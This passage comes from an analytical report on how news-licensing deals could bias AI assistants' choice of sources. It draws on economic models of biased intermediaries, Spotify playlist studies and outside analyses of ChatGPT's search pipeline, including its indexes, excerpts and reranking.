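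In the version with two periods, the platform and the outside provider negotiate a new fee before the second one. Subscribers don't know at the start which content suits them, and they learn something from what the platform recommends. This gives the platform two reasons to distort its early recommendations:

- If it recommends its own content more often, more subscribers conclude that this content suits them. The platform could then manage better without the outside provider, and can insist on a lower fee. Drugov and Jeon call this the outside-option effect.
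- The platform also wants subscribers to expect a lot from the full service, because they will then pay more for it. This favours whichever content is better on average, even if it belongs to the outside provider. They call this the perceived-surplus effect.

When the platform's content and the outside provider's are equally good, the platform recommends its own to everyone in the first period unless it can claim more than two thirds of the gains from a deal. When the provider's content is better and the platform has strong bargaining power, recommendations can be biased towards the provider instead. In either case, both companies earn less than they would without the bias, because subscribers expect it and pay less. The platform would like to promise unbiased recommendations, but subscribers would have no way to check that it kept the promise.

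AI companies mostly do not own newspapers, so Drugov and Jeon's model does not fit them exactly. The closest equivalent to a platform's own content is whatever the assistant could use without the partner, such as other partners' articles, open web pages and the AI model's memory. This extension is plausible, but Drugov and Jeon do not prove it. A company with a fixed-fee deal about to expire might want users to get used to answers without that partner, which would make b negative. Or it might show a famous newspaper more often to persuade people that the assistant is worth paying for.

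### Evidence from Spotify playlists

*Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) tests whether Spotify favours cheaper music, using its curators' rankings of songs on the New Music Friday playlists in 2017. If songs from one group tend to do better than others with the same rank, the curators have underrated that group. By this test, the rankings favoured music from independent labels.

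*Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024), a larger study, followed 519,810 new songs between 2017 and 2020. It measured promotion by the number of playlist places a song received, weighted by each playlist's followers. The independent labels' share of promotion for new music rose from 38% to 55%. Each additional thousand playlist followers brought a song about 6.6 more streams a day.

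Independent music is probably cheaper for Spotify than music from the major labels. Aguiar told the University of Zurich that the major labels use their market power to get higher royalties per song, so Spotify can cut its costs by offering more independent music. The bias is therefore in the direction that Bourreau and Gaudin's model predicts when royalties are taken as given.

The case for a cost motive is incomplete. Licensing terms are confidential, so the researchers could not compare royalties with promotion song by song. Some of the increase also came from Spotify testing many more independent songs and finding ones that people liked, which is good curation. The 2024 study found a bias only by comparison with playlists run by the major labels, which may well favour their own artists. Other curators, who have no obvious royalty bill to reduce, also promoted independent music more than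 the major labels did on their playlists, so saving money cannot be the whole explanation.

### A marketplace for individual facts

A marketplace could remove some of the incentive to steer by fixing what the AI company pays for an answer and dividing the money afterwards. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) proposed such a design in October in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*. Several of them work at Microsoft, which has its own content marketplace.

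Before any user asks a question, their system breaks each article into "blocks", each containing one fact or one piece of commentary. It merges blocks that report the same thing and records which publishers carried them and when. The assistant writes its answer from these blocks and cites the ones it used, and the system looks up whom to pay.

Each question is worth the same amount of money. If that amount is 1 cent and an answer uses ten blocks, each block earns 0.1 cents. If 20 publishers carried one of those blocks, each gets 0.005 cents for it under an equal split. Under a rule that rewards the first to publish, one of them gets the full 0.1 cents and the other 19 get nothing.

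Mobius and colleagues tried this on 1,974 questions that people had asked a search engine about the war between the United States and Iran. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each block cited in the answers. When the system looked only at the articles retrieved for each question, the average was 1.23. A payment scheme based only on the retrieved articles would therefore treat most facts as exclusive to whichever publisher's article the assistant happened to retrieve. Mobius and colleagues point out that any bias in retrieval would then directly bias the payments.

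The design weakens steering in two ways. First, the company pays the same for an answer whichever newspaper the answer draws on, so it saves nothing by avoiding any one of them. Second, a publisher can earn money for a fact even if the assistant read it elsewhere. If the Courier and the Harwick Gazette both report that a water main has burst, and the assistant reads only the Courier, the Gazette still gets its share under the equal split. The company would therefore find it hard to pressure the Gazette by leaving it out.

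This protection does not extend to exclusive material. A publisher earns nothing from a block that no answer cites, so a company could still hurt a publisher by ignoring its scoops or columnists. Blocks carried by only one publisher made up 10.5% of the cited news blocks and 49.3% of the cited commentary blocks. The design also does not change b, so a company that had promised the Courier prominence could keep linking to the Courier while sharing the money with the Gazette.

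The bill stays fixed only if every block costs the same. If the company paid nothing for blocks from publishers outside the marketplace, it would again have a reason to prefer free material. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in training. Schemes that pay authors according to their measured influence on a model can reward the company for shifting credit to works that cost it nothing.

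Mobius and colleagues do not set a price per question or model how publishers would respond to the payments. They also measure only blocks that the assistant cited, so the results still depend on which articles the search engine supplied.

A simpler option is to pay for production instead of use. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) describes a licence whose price is proportional to the amount of new content a publisher produces. Each extra citation would cost the AI company nothing, and the publisher would still have a reason to keep reporting. But it would also have a reason to publish more articles of lower quality.

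### Where the comparison with streaming fails

A streaming service needs a licence for every song, so if it plays less of one label's music, it usually has to pay another label. An assistant can often use a free page on the open web instead. As long as such pages remain available, a usage fee should push an assistant away from a partner more strongly than royalties push Spotify away from a label. The risk of a lawsuit over using the free page reduces this effect, though the law is unsettled. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes how the outcome of American cases on AI training depends on their facts and perhaps on the judge, which leaves developers with little guidance in advance.

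News also has closer substitutes than music. A streaming service "must have" the catalogue of each major label to survive, according to a US Copyright Royalty Board ruling quoted by Aguiar and colleagues. Few newspapers are that essential. A fan will not accept another singer's song as a replacement, but 20 newspapers can report the same fact about a ceasefire, so an AI company can replace an expensive source with a cheap one without changing the content of the answer. Exclusive investigations are the exception because, like hit songs, they have few close substitutes.

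AI users also differ from the listeners in Bourreau and Gaudin's model, who know which mix they want and pay less for a worse one. This discourages the service from favoring cheaper content. Someone reading an AI answer rarely knows what a better source would have added, so this deterrent is probably weaker for AI assistants.

Many news deals appear to pay a fixed fee, so an AI company would not save on royalties by steering users to cheaper sources, the incentive in most of the streaming models. For those partners, promises to display their content, legal risk and the next negotiation are likely to matter more. A study that grouped fixed-fee and usage-fee partners together could find an average effect close to zero even if the deals were changing many answers, because the effects for the two kinds of partner might cancel out.

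## Two-sided markets: when favouring a partner hurts users

An AI company can favour a partner without making its users worse off. If the extra readers lead the partner to publish better journalism, users may benefit overall, although some of them get a less suitable source. Economists have studied the same problem in shopping malls, financial advice and search engines. In most of their models sellers pay an intermediary, whereas in a content deal the AI company pays the publisher, so the results need some adapting.

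### Why platforms pay some participants and charge others

In a two-sided market, a platform serves two groups that each value the other's presence. Players want a games console with many games, and developers want one with many players. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) showed that such a platform has to decide how to split its price between the two groups as well as how much to charge in total.

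In their basic model, the volume of transactions depends on the share of buyers willing to take part multiplied by the share of sellers. If 60% of buyers and 50% of sellers are willing, 30% of the possible transactions happen. Suppose the platform then charges buyers a cent less and sellers a cent more. If the share of willing buyers rises to 66% and the share of willing sellers falls only to 48%, almost 32% of the possible transactions happen, and the platform still collects the same total on each. The platform will keep shifting the price until moving another cent would lose as many transactions as it gained.

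One group may pay nothing, or even receive money. Console makers take a loss on players and earn their profit from developers, and newspapers have long done the same with readers and advertisers. Rochet and Tirole also mention that hosts sometimes pay celebrities to attend a party because they attract other guests, who may pay a hefty fee.

A famous newspaper may attract users to an AI assistant as a celebrity would. The company that runs the assistant pays the newspaper partly because users will trust an assistant that draws on it, and recovers the money from subscriptions and advertisements.

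The comparison between AI assistants and two-sided markets works only if publishers also want something from users, such as visits or recognition. If an AI company pays only to obtain text or avoid a lawsuit, the publisher is simply a supplier, and the theory of two-sided markets adds little.

Rochet and Tirole compared the price split between the two sides that a monopoly would choose with the one that would be best for society. The monopoly considers only how many transactions it gains or loses at the margin. The best split also depends on how much a typical transaction is worth to the people on the other side. By the same logic, an AI company has little reason to pay for the Harwick Gazette, which would bring in few new users, even if those few need it badly.

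### When users rely on one assistant

Publishers can deal with several AI companies at once, as Condé Nast does. If each user consults only one assistant, this creates what economists call a competitive bottleneck, in which the AI companies compete for users but each controls access to its own. The German Cartel Office, quoted in IPdigIT's *An introduction to the economics of platform competition part 3* (2020), described such platforms as providing "monopolistic access" to their users.

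In most such markets, the platform uses this power to charge suppliers more, but an AI company can use it to pay publishers less. A newspaper that needs ChatGPT's users may accept a low fee, or leave its site open to OpenAI's crawler for free.

How much power the company has depends on its users' habits. Rochet and Tirole give the example of a shop, which can more easily turn down American Express if most of its American Express customers also carry a Visa card. Similarly, a newspaper could more easily refuse a deal with OpenAI if most ChatGPT users also used Gemini or still visited the newspaper's own site.

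Publishers don't necessarily lose from this arrangement. Belleflamme and Peitz (2018) found that when one side of a market becomes able to join several platforms, that side can gain while the other loses, or both may gain. The conventional view is that the side able to join several platforms loses and the other gains.

### Sending customers to the wrong shop first

A bottleneck gives an AI company power over publishers, but that does not explain why the company would give users a worse source. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, offer one explanation, using a model of a platform that directs customers to two shops. Each customer has a favourite, but only the platform knows which shop it is. Customers visit one shop at a time, each visit takes some effort, and the platform earns money from every visit. The platform chooses how often to send customers to their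 favourite first, and in the basic model customers know this frequency.

Suppose a visit to the favourite shop is worth 80 cents to a customer and a visit to the other 20 cents. Across 100 customers, the cost of a visit is spread evenly from nothing to $1. If the platform always recommends the favourite, the 80 customers whose cost is below 80 cents will visit it. Only the 20 whose cost is below 20 cents will also visit the other shop.

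Now the platform sends people to a shop at random. Half of them reach the wrong one first and have to make a second trip, so the average visit is worth only 60 cents and 60 customers come. The 20 with the lowest costs visit both shops as before. Half of the other 40 go to the wrong shop first.

| Recommendations | Customers | Visits to favourite shop | Visits to other shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the favourite | 80 | 80 | 20 |
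| At random | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Diverting customers replaces 20 visits to their favourite shop with 20 visits to the less suitable one, which raises the platform's income if it earns more per visit to the less suitable shop. If it earns 1 cent per visit to the favourite and 3 cents per visit to the other, its income rises from $1.40 to $1.80.

A platform that also charges for access loses more when customers leave. If each customer in the example also paid 3 cents in subscription fees, losing 20 of them would cost 60 cents, more than the 40-cent gain. (This ignores customers put off by the subscription price.) Jullien and Hagiu, in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, likewise found that platforms that charge consumers for access have weaker incentives to divert them. The paid version of an assistant should therefore be less prone to diverting users than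 the free one.

Diversion makes customers worse off if the shops and their prices stay the same. But Hagiu and Jullien note that diversion can change both. A shop that receives more lukewarm customers has a reason to cut its prices, and a less popular shop may survive on the diverted visits. Similarly, an assistant that sent some readers to small newspapers could help those papers stay open. Content deals probably have the opposite effect, since they go mostly to well-known publishers.

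For an AI company, the equivalent of income from a visit is whatever it gains by using one source instead of another, such as credit towards a display promise or a saving on usage fees. The harm to users differs, because Hagiu and Jullien's customers always reach their favourite shop after an extra trip, whereas someone who gets an answer based on the wrong newspaper usually stops there and never sees the right one.

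### Commissions and the adviser's conscience

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, studied advisers such as mortgage brokers and doctors. Two firms, A and B, each offer the adviser a commission. The adviser has private information about which product suits the customer, and loses an amount w if the customer buys the wrong one. The loss could be a fine, future business or a bad conscience. The adviser recommends A if the chance that A is the better match is at least

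1/2 − (commission from A − commission from B) / 2w

If w is 10 cents and A pays 4 cents more than B, the adviser recommends A whenever A has at least a 30% chance of being the better match. With equal commissions, the threshold is 50% and the advice is unbiased.

This restates the previous section's rule for choosing sources, with w in place of the value of a satisfied user. It also shows how a content deal can work like a commission even though the AI company is the one paying. A newspaper that cuts its usage fee by 0.4 cents affects the choice of source as much as if it had paid the AI company that amount.

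Inderst and Ottaviani found that when the two firms have equal costs, their commissions are equal and cancel out, so the advice is unbiased however little the adviser cares about the customer. Assistants are unlikely to reach this balance, because a newspaper with no contract cannot match the terms a partner offers for displaying its content, and a partner that charges per use cannot compete on price with a free page.

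When A has lower costs than B, it makes more on each sale, so it pays the higher commission and sells more. This partly benefits society, because A's product takes fewer resources to make. The adviser can, in effect, learn from the commissions which product is cheaper to supply.

Firms pay lower commissions when they have to disclose them. A firm that raises a hidden commission gets more recommendations and can keep its price the same. If the commission is public, customers realise that recommendations of the product are now less reliable and will pay less for it. Disclosure reduces the commission of A, the more efficient firm, more than B's, so A loses some sales to B. That helps if advisers care little about suitability, because A was selling too much. If they care a great deal, A was selling too little, and disclosure makes this worse. Ottaviani described the first case in Kellogg Insight's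 *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, saying that where a broker's future reputation does not matter, "disclosure is actually good policy".

This conclusion does not transfer directly to AI answers, because it depends on customers paying a price for the recommended product. A reader who learns that the Courier has a content deal cannot pay less for the Courier's part of the answer. They can only trust that part less or look elsewhere, and neither necessarily costs the Courier money if its fee is fixed.

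### How bias can improve the favoured product

In these two models, product quality is fixed. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) lets the sellers respond to the bias by changing what they offer. The intermediary owns one of two sellers. Some customers can judge the sellers for themselves, while the rest rely on the intermediary, which steers them towards its own seller if they only slightly prefer the rival.

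If the sellers are equally good, each would normally serve half the market. When 80% of customers rely on the intermediary and it redirects a tenth of them to the favoured seller, that seller's share rises to 58% and the rival's falls to 42%. Having more customers gives the favoured seller a stronger reason to raise its profit per customer. This can help or harm customers, depending on how the seller does it.

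De Cornière and Taylor call sellers' and customers' interests congruent if a better offer comes with a higher profit per customer. One of their examples is a website funded by advertising. Better writers cost the same however many people read them, and advertisers pay more to appear beside better content. Interests conflict if the cheapest way to make customers better off is to take less profit from each of them. Price competition is the standard case, since the seller's gain from a higher price is the customer's loss.

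Suppose two newspapers have 500,000 readers each. An investigation would cost either paper $11,000 and bring in an extra 2 cents of advertising revenue per reader, or $10,000, so neither undertakes it. If an intermediary steers 100,000 of the rival's readers to the paper it favours, the investigation would bring that paper $12,000, so the paper undertakes it. Its readers get better journalism, and some of those who were steered may gain more from this than they lose by reading their second choice.

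The result depends on the numbers. If the investigation cost $9,000, both papers would have run one without any steering. The bias would leave the rival with 400,000 readers and $8,000 in extra advertising, so it would drop its investigation, and its remaining readers would be worse off.

In the full model, bias always harms customers under conflict, because it sends more of them to a seller whose offer has got worse. Under congruence it can help them overall, but only if improving quality is cheap enough and customers don't much mind which seller they get.

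The same distinction determines which remedies work:

| Remedy | Interests in conflict | Interests congruent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to give unbiased advice | Customers gain | Customers gain only if quality is costly or tastes differ strongly |
| Equal number of recommendations for each seller | Customers lose | Customers lose |
| Disclosure of the bias | Bias falls but does not disappear | Bias can stay at its maximum |
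| Separating the intermediary from its seller | Customers gain | Customers lose |

Equal treatment fails because it guarantees each seller half of the customers who rely on advice. The sellers then compete only for the other customers, and both make worse offers. A rule that gave every publisher a fixed share of an assistant's citations would have the same flaw.

Disclosure fails under congruence because the favoured seller is better on average, so customers have good reason to follow advice they know is biased. Under conflict the favoured seller is worse, so if the intermediary recommended it to everyone, customers who knew this would do the opposite. The intermediary therefore has to limit the bias to keep its advice worth following.

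AI companies don't usually own their partners, but a long contract can have effects similar to ownership. De Cornière and Taylor point out that an intermediary and a seller can replicate ownership by contract if they agree on terms before the seller chooses its quality and price. A five-year deal that promises prominence might come close, while a deal that the two sides renegotiate every few months would be more like separate ownership.

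### Which case fits publishers

Applying De Cornière and Taylor's categories to publishers is an inference, because they do not discuss content licences. Which category a publisher falls into seems to depend on how it earns money from an additional reader.

A licence fee can pay for reporting, but that doesn't by itself make publishers' and users' interests congruent. In the model, the favoured seller improves its offer because it then earns more from each customer. A publisher on a fixed fee gets the same amount this year whether its articles are good or bad, and its owners can spend the money on reporters or keep it as profit. The next contract provides some incentive, since a newspaper that users value can ask for more, but that reward may be several years away.

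A flat usage fee falls between the two cases. If the AI company pays 0.5 cents per use, it pays the same for an investigation as for a rewritten press release. Better articles may still earn the publisher more by winning it more uses. But the uses it gains through favouritism don't depend on quality, so they give it no extra reason to improve. In de Cornière and Taylor's equations, bias has no effect on quality when profit per customer is held constant, so users get some less suitable sources and nothing in return. A contract that paid more for original reporting would bring publishers closer to congruence.

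In theory, advertising on a publisher's own site fits the congruent case well, but it earns money only if readers click through from the answer, and few do.

Conflict is more likely with buying guides that earn affiliate commissions, which shops pay when a reader follows a link and buys something. Suppose a guide earns $2 for each sale of the best kettle and $2.40 for each sale of a worse one, and one reader in ten buys whatever it recommends. The guide would earn $100 from 500 readers if it honestly recommended the best kettle, but only $96 if it recommended the worse one, because 100 careful readers would leave.

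Then an assistant starts sending the guide another 500 readers, who don't compare it with other guides. The guide now earns $200 by recommending the better kettle and $216 by recommending the worse one. The assistant's favouritism has made the guide less honest, including to the readers who found it themselves. If the assistant only summarised the guide and nobody followed its links, the guide would earn no commission from these readers and would no longer earn more by recommending the worse kettle.

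Subscriptions are harder to classify. A newspaper that gains a large captive audience could raise its price, which would hurt readers, or invest in better coverage and charge a little more for it. In de Cornière and Taylor's model with both price and quality, congruence is more likely when competition is intense and quality is cheap. Competition is intense for routine news, which has many close substitutes, but investigations are expensive. A paywall creates a more direct conflict. The newspaper may want the answer to include just enough of an article to sell a subscription, while the user wants the part that answers their question.

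The same publisher can fall into different categories for different questions, since it may run both a newsroom and a shopping section. The case for harmless favouritism rests on the assumption that publishers change their journalism in response to exposure in AI answers. However, many news deals appear to pay a fixed fee, and few users click through. Under the contracts that seem most common, publishers therefore have little financial reason to do so, and users probably get few benefits to offset any loss from a less suitable source.

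### What limits the bias

Users can punish a biased assistant by leaving. In Hagiu and Jullien's example, this threat can be enough to keep the platform honest, but only if customers can see how accurate the recommendations are. Suppose the payments are reversed, so that the platform earns 3 cents from a visit to the favourite shop and 1 cent from a visit to the other. The platform then earns more from honest recommendations ($2.60) than from random ones ($2.20).

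If customers can't see how accurate the recommendations are, the platform can attract all 80 of them by promising honesty and then recommend shops at random. Its income rises to $2.90, and 30 people make an unnecessary visit. But sensible customers will foresee this and expect random recommendations from the start, so only 60 come and the platform earns $2.20. Both sides would be better off if the platform could prove its honesty, so Hagiu and Jullien conclude that a platform should want to commit publicly to its level of accuracy.

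AI companies have made public statements of this kind, such as OpenAI's assurance that partners would not automatically get priority in ChatGPT search. But a promise restrains a company much less if nobody can check whether the company has kept it. The designs of commercial recommendation systems are typically secret, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) note in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, so outside researchers must rely on published science and what companies choose to reveal.

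Reputation has a similar weakness. Inderst and Ottaviani consider an adviser who loses the right to practise if a recommendation turns out badly. Such an adviser is more careful when they expect to earn more in future. By this logic, a company with hundreds of millions of users should be very careful. Perplexity removed advertisements over concerns about trust, which suggests that such concerns do influence AI companies.

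In that model, however, everyone finds out whether the product suited the customer. Suppose an AI company loses 5 cents of business each time a user notices that it chose the worse of two sources, and one source is 0.4 cents cheaper to use than the other. If users notice every bad choice, the company will use the cheaper source when it has at least a 46% chance of being the better one. If they notice one bad choice in ten, the expected loss from each falls to 0.5 cents, and the company will use the cheaper source when that chance is at least 10%.

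Users are more likely to notice some mistakes than others. Someone who buys a bad kettle finds out within weeks and may blame the assistant, but a reader given a thin account of a council meeting may never learn that another newspaper had the full story. Even the Harwick resident who falls ill from the tap water might blame the water company and never discover that the assistant left out the Gazette's warning. Reputation should therefore be a stronger check on shopping advice than on news, and weakest on omissions.

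People also rarely look for alternatives. Calvano and colleagues describe a study that used a browser extension to record the behaviour of a large number of Amazon customers. Shoppers seldom looked beyond the first couple of results, even though the others were on the same site. AI answers often don't show the alternatives.

Competition between assistants might help users, depending on what the assistants compete for. Hagiu and Jullien sketch two extreme cases, without a full model. If shops are available on every platform and each customer uses only one, the platforms compete for customers and offer them the most accurate recommendations. If each shop joins only one platform and customers use several, the platforms compete for shops. Recommendations then serve the shops' interests and may be less accurate than a monopoly's.

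According to this argument, publishers that sell to several AI companies therefore help users, because no company has to win those publishers over by giving their content special prominence. Exclusive contracts would be more worrying, especially if users could switch freely between assistants. That freedom could hurt users because a company has less reason to compete for people it will reach anyway.

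A user who asks two assistants the same question may discover a source that one of them omitted, which is another advantage of using several assistants that the sketch leaves out. This check is weaker when the assistants have the same partners. If ChatGPT and Siri AI both favour the same national newspapers, their answers will tend to agree, and the user may take this as a sign that nothing is missing.

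## Where a deal could enter the making of an answer

To answer a question, an AI assistant decides whether to search, writes its own search queries, chooses an index or feed, fetches excerpts, reranks them, writes the answer, attaches citations and displays the links. A content deal could affect any of these steps, either by design or as a side effect of how a partner's articles reach the assistant.

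ChatGPT in mid-2026 is the best-documented example. According to Rudzki's *ChatGPT built its own search index* (2026), the data ChatGPT sent to users' browsers from 21 May to 21 July included a label, result_source, that recorded where each search result came from. Several search consultants used the labels to trace how ChatGPT finds its sources. One of the most detailed studies, Resoneo's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), covers 1,249 answers that the French consultancy captured in July on free and paid accounts.

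These analysts have a commercial interest in the subject. Resoneo sells search consulting, and Rudzki's employer, Peec AI, sells software for monitoring AI search. Most of their potential customers have no content deal and would like to hear that they can compete without one. But anyone with a ChatGPT account could check the labels at the time, and the analysts corrected one another in public.

### Deciding whether to search

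ChatGPT doesn't search the web for every question. In *How ChatGPT Actually Picks Sources*, Mohanadasan, who runs an agency that sells help with AI search, found in June 2026 that ChatGPT first sorted each question into one of six categories and answered those in the "text" category from memory. He chose ten questions that needed current information, and ChatGPT answered three without searching, including one about the latest treatment guidelines for type 2 diabetes. He used a single account, so the proportion may differ for other users. The search agency salt.agency separately found that 31% of responses fell into the text category.

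When ChatGPT answers from memory, a partner's feed and display licence have no effect. OpenAI could favour partners by making ChatGPT search more readily on subjects where it has promised to display their work. A usage fee could unintentionally do the opposite by making each search more expensive. Engineers trying to save money might then let the assistant answer more questions from memory, and users would get older information.

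ChatGPT can also skip a search by reusing an answer. According to Resoneo, its settings describe a store that keeps answers for 24 hours and supplies one when a new question is close enough in meaning to an earlier one. If a deal had skewed the stored answer, everyone who asked a similar question during that time could get the same skew.

### Writing the search queries

ChatGPT often puts names in its queries that the user never mentioned. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT*, found such names in the first query of 21 out of 27 conversations. When Mohanadasan asked for the best AI note-taking app, ChatGPT's first query included Granola, Notion AI, Otter and several other products. ChatGPT had not fetched anything yet, so the names came from the model.

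In a sample of 57 conversations, 68.9% of the brands that ChatGPT named in its queries appeared in the answer, compared with 2.1% of those whose pages it only fetched. This gap probably exists partly because the model names brands that are well known or suit the question.

Most of these conversations were about software, but a query can also single out a newspaper. Mohanadasan's *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool* describes a query format that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, with a slot for the websites to search. One of the news queries he captured covered only The Guardian and Sky Sports. The Guardian is an OpenAI partner, but ChatGPT might well have searched such a famous newspaper anyway.

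A query restricted to certain sites excludes every other publisher before any comparison, so favouritism at this step would be hard to correct later. *Inside ChatGPT’s retrieval stack*, a Search Engine Land article by Resoneo's co-founder, reports that such queries made up 3.5% of queries in ChatGPT's fast "instant" mode on free accounts, but 58.1% in its slower "thinking" mode on paid accounts at high effort.

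OpenAI could instruct the model to try partners' sites first. In *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, Mohanadasan found that each conversation carries a hidden message named sources_and_filters_prompt. OpenAI removes the message's text before it reaches the browser, so outsiders can tell that ChatGPT has instructions about sources but not whether they mention partners.

A deal could also affect the queries by accident. If a training licence gave the model more of a newspaper's articles to learn from, the model might name that newspaper in more of its queries.

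### Choosing an index or feed

ChatGPT then gets results from one or more suppliers. The result_source label had four common values:

| Label | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| labrador | OpenAI's own index, supplemented by press feeds and partner platforms |
| bright | Google results collected by Bright Data, a web-scraping company |
| oxylabs | Google news results collected by Oxylabs, a rival scraping company |
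| serp | Another supplier of search results, seen mostly on news questions |

Resoneo traced bright to Google by repeating ChatGPT's queries on Google and Bing. About one in three bright results appeared on Google's first page, compared with only one in twenty on Bing's.

The supplier depended on the account and the question. The next table shows the share of search results that came from labrador in Resoneo's data, for free accounts in instant mode and paid accounts in thinking mode. Nearly all the rest came from Google.

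| Type of question | Free, instant mode | Paid, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stable information | 100% | 1% |
| A business or place | 100% | 3% |
| A product to buy | 98% | 1% |
| News and live information | 53% | 0% |

These shares vary with the questions. In another batch, about half of which concerned news, labrador supplied 24% of the results in thinking mode.

Resoneo's co-founder attributes the split to cost. OpenAI can query its own index quickly and without paying anyone, whereas scraped Google results cost money, so OpenAI keeps them mainly for paying users who are willing to wait. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but the explanation fits the pattern.

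If deals influence which articles labrador contains or how it ranks them, this would mostly affect free users, who make up more than 90% of all users according to Search Engine Land. Paying users in thinking mode mostly got results that Google had ranked, and OpenAI's deals have no obvious influence on Google's ranking. The difference persisted in August, when free users gained a slower mode called Think. Think took 74.7% of its results from labrador and 3.1% from ordinary Google results, while paid Thinking still took 75.3% from Google.

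The choice of supplier strongly affects the sources. In *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, Green put 1,000 questions to ChatGPT about ten times each, and labrador was the main supplier in 88.1% of the 9,946 completed runs. When two runs of the same question used the same supplier, the overlap between their lists of web pages averaged 0.273, where 1 would mean identical lists. When the suppliers differed, it averaged 0.149. A researcher who compared ChatGPT's sources before and after a deal could therefore mistake a change of supplier for an effect of the contract.

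### The mistaken "licensed tier"

A deal could affect answers most directly through an index that only partners could enter, and for a few weeks labrador looked like one. In June, Mohanadasan logged about 1,240 source records on his own paid account. The labrador results came from established publishers such as Reuters, The Wall Street Journal and Wikipedia, several of which had deals with OpenAI. He wrote that labrador "looks like a licensed tier".

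Then Simone De Palma, a reader with a free account in Italy, reported that every publisher citation there carried the labrador label, including those to small Italian sites. Mohanadasan repeated his tests and withdrew the claim, writing "I over-reached". On his paid account, labrador supplied mostly large media companies, and he had assumed that it did so for everyone. Search Engine Journal dates the withdrawal to 14 July. His original claim had already spread, and salt.agency describes labrador as heavily gated by official partnerships with OpenAI.

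Resoneo's data support the correction. Among results from the same supplier, those from hundreds of outlets without a deal had the same format, length and freshness as those from OpenAI's partners. The study gives no separate figures for the two groups, so it's unclear how small a difference it could have detected. Still, it makes the simplest kind of favouritism unlikely, in which only partners get into the index or ChatGPT routinely receives much fuller text from them.

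The study does not test which results ChatGPT selects or how it orders them. Suppose 20 equally good articles match a query, ten from partners and ten from other publishers, and the index returns eight from partners and two from the others. Even if all ten excerpts had the same format, length and freshness, partners would have four times as many chances to be cited. Search Engine Journal points out that neither Resoneo nor Mohanadasan looked at whether a deal makes a page more likely to be cited.

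Nobody can now repeat the work in the same way, because the labels disappeared from ChatGPT's data on 21 July 2026. Resoneo has since inferred the supplier from features such as the length of the excerpt, and says this method is right about 98% of the time. Labrador still seems to be in use. In November, LLMrefs, which sells AI search tools, reported on a leaked prompt in which labrador was the faster of two search indexes.

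### Fetching excerpts

ChatGPT writes most answers from very little text. For an ordinary web page, labrador supplies the address, the full title and about the first 200 characters. Google results are about as short. In Resoneo's data, ChatGPT listed 61,332 pages as sources but opened only 759 of them (1.2%), almost all in thinking mode on paid accounts.

ChatGPT cited 74% of the pages it opened, compared with 7% of those it retrieved but didn't open. Opening a page probably makes ChatGPT more likely to cite it, but the model also tends to open pages that already look useful.

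A licence could matter at this stage if it let ChatGPT open a paywalled article, as in the Harwick example, where only the Courier had the laboratory results. But ChatGPT mostly opened regulations, official documents and other primary sources, so newspapers probably gained little from such access in July.

News articles often come with more text than other pages. Labrador supplied news summaries of about 1,100 characters. A machine apparently wrote them, since Resoneo could not find any of them word for word on the web. Articles from outlets without a deal also had these summaries.

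Partners can also send articles directly to OpenAI, according to Jérôme Salomon of the search company Oncrawl, who worked with Resoneo. Such articles can appear in ChatGPT before a crawler has visited them. Reuters may supply articles this way. It appeared 120 times in the ChatGPT answers but never in ten dedicated tests through OpenAI's developer interface, which suggests its articles reach ChatGPT through a separate channel.

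A feed could keep the copies of partners' articles fresher, even if nobody intended to favour them. Labrador's excerpt of an ordinary page stays the same until OpenAI's search crawler returns, and sometimes for longer. About 13% of excerpts were more than a month behind the latest crawl. If the Harwick Gazette replaced a report that the water was safe with a notice to boil it, ChatGPT might keep using the old text. But a correction from the Courier could arrive through its feed within minutes.

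Articles from a feed might also come with more text. In one answer, Le Monde appeared seven times with the label "news" and a 180-word summary, and once with the label "search" and a 32-word excerpt. Resoneo thinks the news label means that the publisher sent the article to OpenAI. But it also found that hundreds of outlets without a deal get long summaries, so either some publishers can use the feed without a licence, or the label doesn't reliably show how an article arrived.

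### Reranking

A reranker scores each result on how well it fits the question and puts the highest-scoring results first. Suppose a non-partner's article scores 0.71 and a partner's scores 0.69. If the system adds 0.03 to every partner article's score, the partner's article rises to 0.72 and moves ahead.

A bonus of this size would not change the order in most clear-cut cases. If the outsider's lead over the partner were spread evenly between 0 and 0.30 across many questions, the bonus would reverse the order in one question out of ten. In these cases the outsider's article would fit the question only slightly better, but the user could need it much more, because the score measures only fit. For example, the Gazette's boil notice could score 0.71 and the Courier's report that the water was safe 0.69.

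The bonus matters most at a cut-off. If the model receives only the top ten results, moving a partner's article from eleventh place to tenth keeps another article from reaching the model.

A partner could also gain at this step without any explicit bonus. *Inside ChatGPT's GPT 5 Search* (Yesilyurt, 2025) describes ChatGPT settings, found in August 2025, that named a reranking model and had freshness scoring switched on. The settings don't show how much weight freshness had, and OpenAI may have changed them since. If the reranker rewards newer copies, a partner with a live feed would have an advantage over a newspaper that has to wait for a crawler. A longer summary could also help, because more of its words might match the question.

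Outsiders can't see how ChatGPT scores web sources. Mohanadasan found no number for quality, authority or trust attached to any of them in ChatGPT's traffic. He found that the cited page was usually among the top 5% of retrieved pages for how closely it matched the claim, but it was the best match only 20% of the time. The site's reputation, chance, a flaw in his measure of matching or, for some publishers, a deal could explain the other cases.

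OpenAI is in a much better position to find out, because it already runs experiments on how ChatGPT chooses results. In mid-August 2026, Rudzki saw one called "prefer-index-over-serp-v3" that affected 8% of chats. He interprets it as a test of OpenAI's own product index against outside search results. OpenAI could test a partner bonus in the same way, if it had one.

### Writing the answer and attaching citations

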